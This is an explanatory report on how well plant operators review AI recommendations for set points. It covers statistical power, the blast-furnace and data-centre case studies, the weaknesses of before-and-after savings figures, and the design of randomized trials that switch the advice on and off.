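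Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. In this example, the statistically significant delays would average about 110 seconds, although the true delay is 60 seconds. A striking result from a few crews is therefore likely to be an overestimate, even if the effect is real.

Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment compared four conditions and used several measures, so its power to detect an effect of this size was not exactly the 23% in this simpler example. But the problem is the same. Wickens and colleagues argue that researchers who claim to have found no effect should show that their experiment could have detected one.

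Yes-or-no outcomes are even less informative. Suppose that eight crews each receive one wrong recommendation and none follows it. If the true rate were 31%, this would still happen about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05.

Even if eight crews made no errors, their true error rate could therefore be almost a third. In the main AutoCAMS experiments, the rates among students who had not seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 74%, so a perfect record would not show that the crews did better than the student group with the lowest rate.

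Giving each crew several wrong recommendations would produce more data, but only the first would show how the crew responds to a system it has no reason to doubt. After that mistake, operators would probably check the system more closely, as the AutoCAMS students did.

Regular training is a more promising source of data because crews have to attend it anyway. The Korean researchers collected 165 records from training in digital control rooms between 2017 and 2019. If trainers included one wrong recommendation in each crew's session, they could build a useful sample within a few years, provided the crews did not warn one another.

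## Do the results hold in working plants?

Recommended set points have probably made some working plants steadier or cheaper to run, but there is little evidence about how well the operators perform. Companies rarely report how often operators follow the advice. The published results from steelworks, power stations and data centres also don't show whether operators catch wrong advice or lose track of what the plant is doing.

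### What a simulator leaves out

People in the formaldehyde experiment faced three upsets in just over an hour, but an operator in a working plant may go weeks without a serious upset. In that time, the system may have made hundreds of minor suggestions and given some false warnings, and the operator may have stopped reading them closely.

Plant operators also have production targets. When the nitrogen supply fails at the methanol tank, the system recommends reducing the pump power. A student loses nothing by doing this, but in a plant it would reduce the supply of methanol to the reactor, and an operator under pressure to meet a target might wait to see whether the reduction was necessary.

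Much of the advice in working plants is about small savings, such as using a little less steam or coal, rather than upsets. An operator who ignores it sets off no alarm and may never find out what that cost. How students treat advice while a tank is losing pressure is therefore a poor guide to how operators treat advice worth half a percent of the fuel bill.

Results can also take much longer to appear. In a blast furnace, a change in the fuel takes about eight hours to have its full effect. If an operator follows a recommendation halfway through an eight-hour shift, the next team sees whether it worked. That makes it hard to learn from experience when to trust the system.

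### Blast furnaces at JFE Steel

The Japanese steelmaker JFE Steel has published some of the most detailed results on advice of this kind. Its blast furnaces turn iron ore into liquid iron at about 1,500 °C. Overheating the iron wastes fuel. *A Human–Machine Interface for Efficient and Stable Blast Furnace Operation* (Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the molten waste drains badly when the iron is too cold, and that a furnace takes more than a month to recover if the iron solidifies. Operators control the temperature mainly by changing how much powdered coal they blow in per tonne of iron, usually by 5 kilograms at a time.

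In 2019 the company described a guidance system that forecasts the temperature and recommends raising, lowering or keeping the coal rate. It sometimes recommended the wrong change because its model ignored both variations in the ore and material that gets stuck on the way down. *An Operator Behavior Model for Thermal Control of Blast Furnace* (Hashimoto, Masuda and Yasuhara, 2022) therefore adds a neural network that imitates skilled operators.

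The network matched the operators' choices 71% of the time. But operators did not change the coal rate in 77% of the test cases, so a program that always recommended no change would have matched them more often. Such a program would be useless, which makes the match rate a poor measure of how good the advice is.

During a 12-day evaluation in the working furnace, operators "mostly followed the guidance", though the paper gives no percentage. The researchers compared temperature errors ten hours after each recommendation, using the root mean square, an average that gives large errors extra weight. The error was 1.3 °C smaller when operators had followed the recommendation than when they had not. For the older guidance, the difference was 0.1 °C.

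The operators chose when to follow the advice, though. If they mostly ignored it when the furnace was behaving strangely, those hours would have ended with larger errors anyway, and the advice would look better than it was. But if they were good at spotting bad advice, ignoring it would have kept the errors small and made the advice look worse than it was.

It is also unclear how often the advice changed what operators did. The researchers counted a recommendation as followed if the operator made the change within an hour, even if they had already planned to. The test data give a rough idea of how common this is. In at least 37% of cases where the network called for a change, operators made the same change within an hour, apparently without having seen its output.

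JFE Steel then moved towards closed-loop control. *Automation on thermal control of blast furnace* (Masuda, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with two modes. In one, the operator must approve each change. In the other, the system makes the change unless the operator rejects it within five seconds. A pop-up window gives the reason, for example that the iron will cool because the operators reduced the coke four hours earlier. *Automatic Control of Hot Metal Temperature* (Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues, 2022) reports results from a similar system that sets the coal rate automatically.

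| What the operator does | Comparison | Temperature error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out recommended changes | Advice followed or not followed | 1.3 °C smaller when followed |
| Approves each change | Periods with the system and periods of manual operation | 1.6 °C smaller with the system |
| Supervises automatic changes | Before and after the system's introduction | 3.4 °C smaller afterwards |

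In the second of these evaluations, operators approved every change as long as the furnace stayed within set limits. This is the only acceptance rate JFE Steel reports, and it may reflect the test plan more than the operators' judgement. The limits could also have favoured the system, because operators took over when the iron was more than 35 °C too hot or 30 °C too cold. Some of the worst hours may therefore have been left out of the system's record while similar hours stayed in the manual one. Masuda and colleagues do not mention removing such hours from both records.

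The 3.4 °C improvement has a different problem. Operators had been keeping the iron hotter than the target to stay clear of the dangerous low temperatures, and the automatic system lowered the average by 4.6 °C. That alone reduces the error, because

(root mean square error)² = (average error)² + (standard deviation)².

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the iron was 8 °C too hot on average, with a standard deviation of 15 °C. The root mean square error would be 17 °C. Lowering the average by 4.6 °C without making the temperature steadier would reduce the error to 15.4 °C. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving up a safety margin operators had chosen deliberately. Hashimoto and colleagues found no increase in dangerously low temperatures, which suggests that the margin was larger than necessary, at least with the new system.

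### From advice to direct control at Google

Google's data centres went through the same change. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, a company article by Gamble and Gao (2018), describes a system that in 2016 began recommending ways to save cooling energy. Operators, who checked the recommendations and implemented them, reported learning some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but said that implementing its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By 2018, the software was controlling the cooling directly.

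The direct system chooses new actions every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If a person needed one minute to check and carry out each set of actions, the work would take almost five hours a day. Advice at this pace can fail because operators don't have time to follow it, even if they trust it completely.

Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency had improved by 12% when direct control launched and by about 30% nine months later. Both figures are relative to performance before AI control, so they don't measure how much direct control improved on the earlier recommendations. The article also doesn't give the share of recommendations that operators followed. The company had a good reason to stop asking operators to enter the values, but it did not publish a test of whether the operators' checks had prevented any mistakes.

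### Company reports from 2026

Some companies still leave the decision to the operator. In November 2026, Evonik described how its Oxeno business uses a system called COMPAS at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Its developers trained AI models on more than a million simulated operating scenarios so that the system could give a recommendation in seconds instead of hours. In the production of 1-butene, a chemical raw material, COMPAS looks for the operating point that meets the product specification with the least energy. It shows its recommendation on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to follow it.

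The company reports about 6% less steam per unit of product and more than 8.8% less CO₂ in the first applications. It doesn't describe a comparison group or report how often operators followed the system's advice. If they followed half of it, following all of it could save much more than 6%. If they followed hardly any, something else probably lowered the steam use.

Honeywell's newer platform goes further than the assistant it launched in March by making automated decisions as well as recommendations. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at a Borouge petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi. The announcement mentions potential efficiency gains but gives no measurements or comparison group. Honeywell also expects the platform to increase each operator's scope of responsibility, which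 could reduce staffing but would leave less time to check each decision.

Experience elsewhere is mixed. Specialists at the chemical company Dow tried an AI adviser from the software company AspenTech on a few control applications and found it added little to their existing tools. Dow has not given it to operators because it costs too much for what it delivers, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*. The same article reports that Albemarle, another chemical company, saves more than $150 million a year through AI and analytics. Speakers at a panel described in Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) said North American companies are more cautious than those in the Middle East, partly because earlier digital experiments disappointed them.

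None of these savings figures measures operator performance. A plant can use less steam because the software found a better operating point, while its operators take just as long to notice a fault and accept wrong set points just as often. A system that helped operators prevent one serious accident in ten years, on the other hand, might have no visible effect on the energy bill.

### Why before-and-after gains are hard to interpret

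A company that introduces a recommendation system in a unit usually changes other things too. Engineers recalibrate sensors, retune controllers and train the staff, and managers pay more attention to the unit. The weather, the raw materials and the production rate also change for unrelated reasons. If the company chose the unit because it had been performing badly, the unit's results would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

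Suppose a unit used 100 tonnes of steam a day before it had the system and 94 afterwards. If a similar unit without the system went from 100 to 96 over the same months, the system's advice may account for only two of the six tonnes saved.

In short tests, normal fluctuation can also look like improvement. *DeepThermal* (2021) describes a system for coal-fired power stations in China. During tests of 1 to 1.5 hours, an operator adjusted the boiler as the system recommended, and combustion efficiency peaked at 0.31% to 0.52% above its starting value. But because efficiency always fluctuates a little, the highest value in an hour will nearly always be above the first one, even if the advice does nothing. An hour with the usual settings would have shown how large a rise to expect without the advice.

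Other reports have similar weaknesses. *A novel intelligent optimization and guidance method for blast furnace* credits a guidance system with reducing the rate of iron loss by up to 17.65% compared with the period before the system was used. A conference abstract on copper extraction, in IIMP's *Track 1*, reports that recommended set points matched or beat the operators' past choices. That evaluation compared measured plant results with the optimiser's predictions. If the model overestimates performance, its recommendations will look better than the operators' choices even if they would do worse in the plant.

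### Switching the advice on and off

Alternating between two ways of running the same plant gives a much fairer comparison than a before-and-after figure. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did this for closed-loop control. For three months at each of two sites, a learning system and the usual rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learning system used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less in a building with shops, restaurants and flats. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

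A plant could test recommendations by showing them on some shifts and hiding them on others, while keeping alarms, procedures and staffing the same. The schedule should be random and balanced, so that every team works day and night shifts both with and without recommendations. Alternating between the two on successive shifts would fail in a plant with two shifts a day, because the day shift would always have them.

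During the shifts without advice, the software should still calculate and record its recommendations. The share of advice followed can then be compared with how often operators choose similar values on their own. If operators enter a value close to the recommended one 80% of the time when they can see it and 55% of the time when they can't, the advice changed their choice in about 25% of cases. Reporting only the 80% would greatly exaggerate the advice's influence.

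Suppose that steam use varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 5% and that the advice really saves 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 0.05 threshold, the trial needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5 / 2)² = 98

shifts of each kind. With three shifts a day, that takes a little over two months, or longer if neighbouring shifts resemble each other.

Trials on slow processes need longer blocks. In a blast furnace, a change made on one shift affects the temperature on the next, so switching the advice on or off every eight hours would credit one team with the effects of another team's decisions. The trial would have to keep the advice on or off for several days at a time and discard the data from roughly the first ten hours of each block.

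Google's operators learned better practices from their system, and operators who had learned this way would also use those practices on shifts without advice. The trial would then underestimate the system's total benefit, although it would still measure what the daily recommendations add.

Such a trial could measure economic gains well but would reveal little about upsets. If a serious upset happens once in 200 shifts, the two-month trial would probably contain only one. Plants would still need simulators to find out whether operators catch dangerous advice.

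### Is the operator's check worth keeping?

If operators approve everything, a recommendation system works much like closed-loop control, only more slowly. Their review helps only if the benefit of catching bad advice outweighs the harm of rejecting good advice. Ranjan and Kaisare point out in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control and Human Operators* that predictive control's moves can be non-intuitive to operators, which makes mistaken rejections a real risk.

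The work of checking grows with the number of recommendations. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is harmful and operators catch 30% of those. They would have to check about 3,300 recommendations to catch one harmful one. At Google's pace, that many would take 11 or 12 days to arrive, and checking them at one minute each would take 56 hours. Few people would stay attentive for that long, and automatic limits could probably catch many of the same errors. A human check makes more sense for JFE Steel's system. The system leaves at least 30 minutes between changes, so an operator would see at most 48 a day, and a single bad mistake could stop the furnace for weeks.

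Operators who review each recommendation can also use information that the software lacks, including things nobody thought to write down. At JFE Steel, operators can see the colour and particle size of the raw material, which are missing from the recorded data. In the cooling trial, the engineers had to write down 59 limits on the system's actions and 24 on the results of those actions. Building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was unacceptable but had difficulty listing every such situation in advance.

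That requires time to think, and five seconds to reject a change is very short, particularly for an operator who is looking at another screen. The temperature in a blast furnace takes hours to respond, so a window of several minutes would do little harm there, unlike at the methanol tank.

Closed-loop control also tends to hand the plant back to operators at difficult moments, when they may be out of practice. JFE Steel's operators take over when the temperature is far from its target, and Hashimoto and colleagues found their automatic system hard to use when a furnace restarts after a stoppage. Google's system instead falls back on the conventional automatic rules, which avoids a sudden handover to a person but works only if those rules suit the situation.

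A consultant quoted by Chemical Processing saw how much an operator's understanding of an automatic controller can matter. When a cooling fan's belt broke, one operator realised that the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting production. He adjusted the controller to hold the feed rate during the repair, and the plant was back to normal within 20 minutes. Another operator on the same type of unit could explain a production cut only by saying that the controller had done it. That operator would have struggled to tell a sensible cut from a mistake, though two cases can't show how common either response is.

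In 2026, JFE Steel's researchers still consider it best to automate more while keeping operators involved. Their new interface lets operators test a change on a model of the furnace and see the predicted effect before deciding what to do. A plant with closed-loop control could preserve some of the same skills by running manually on one quiet shift in 20. If the automation saves 6% of the steam, the saving would fall by about 0.3 percentage points. The manual shifts would also let the plant regularly compare the software with the operators.
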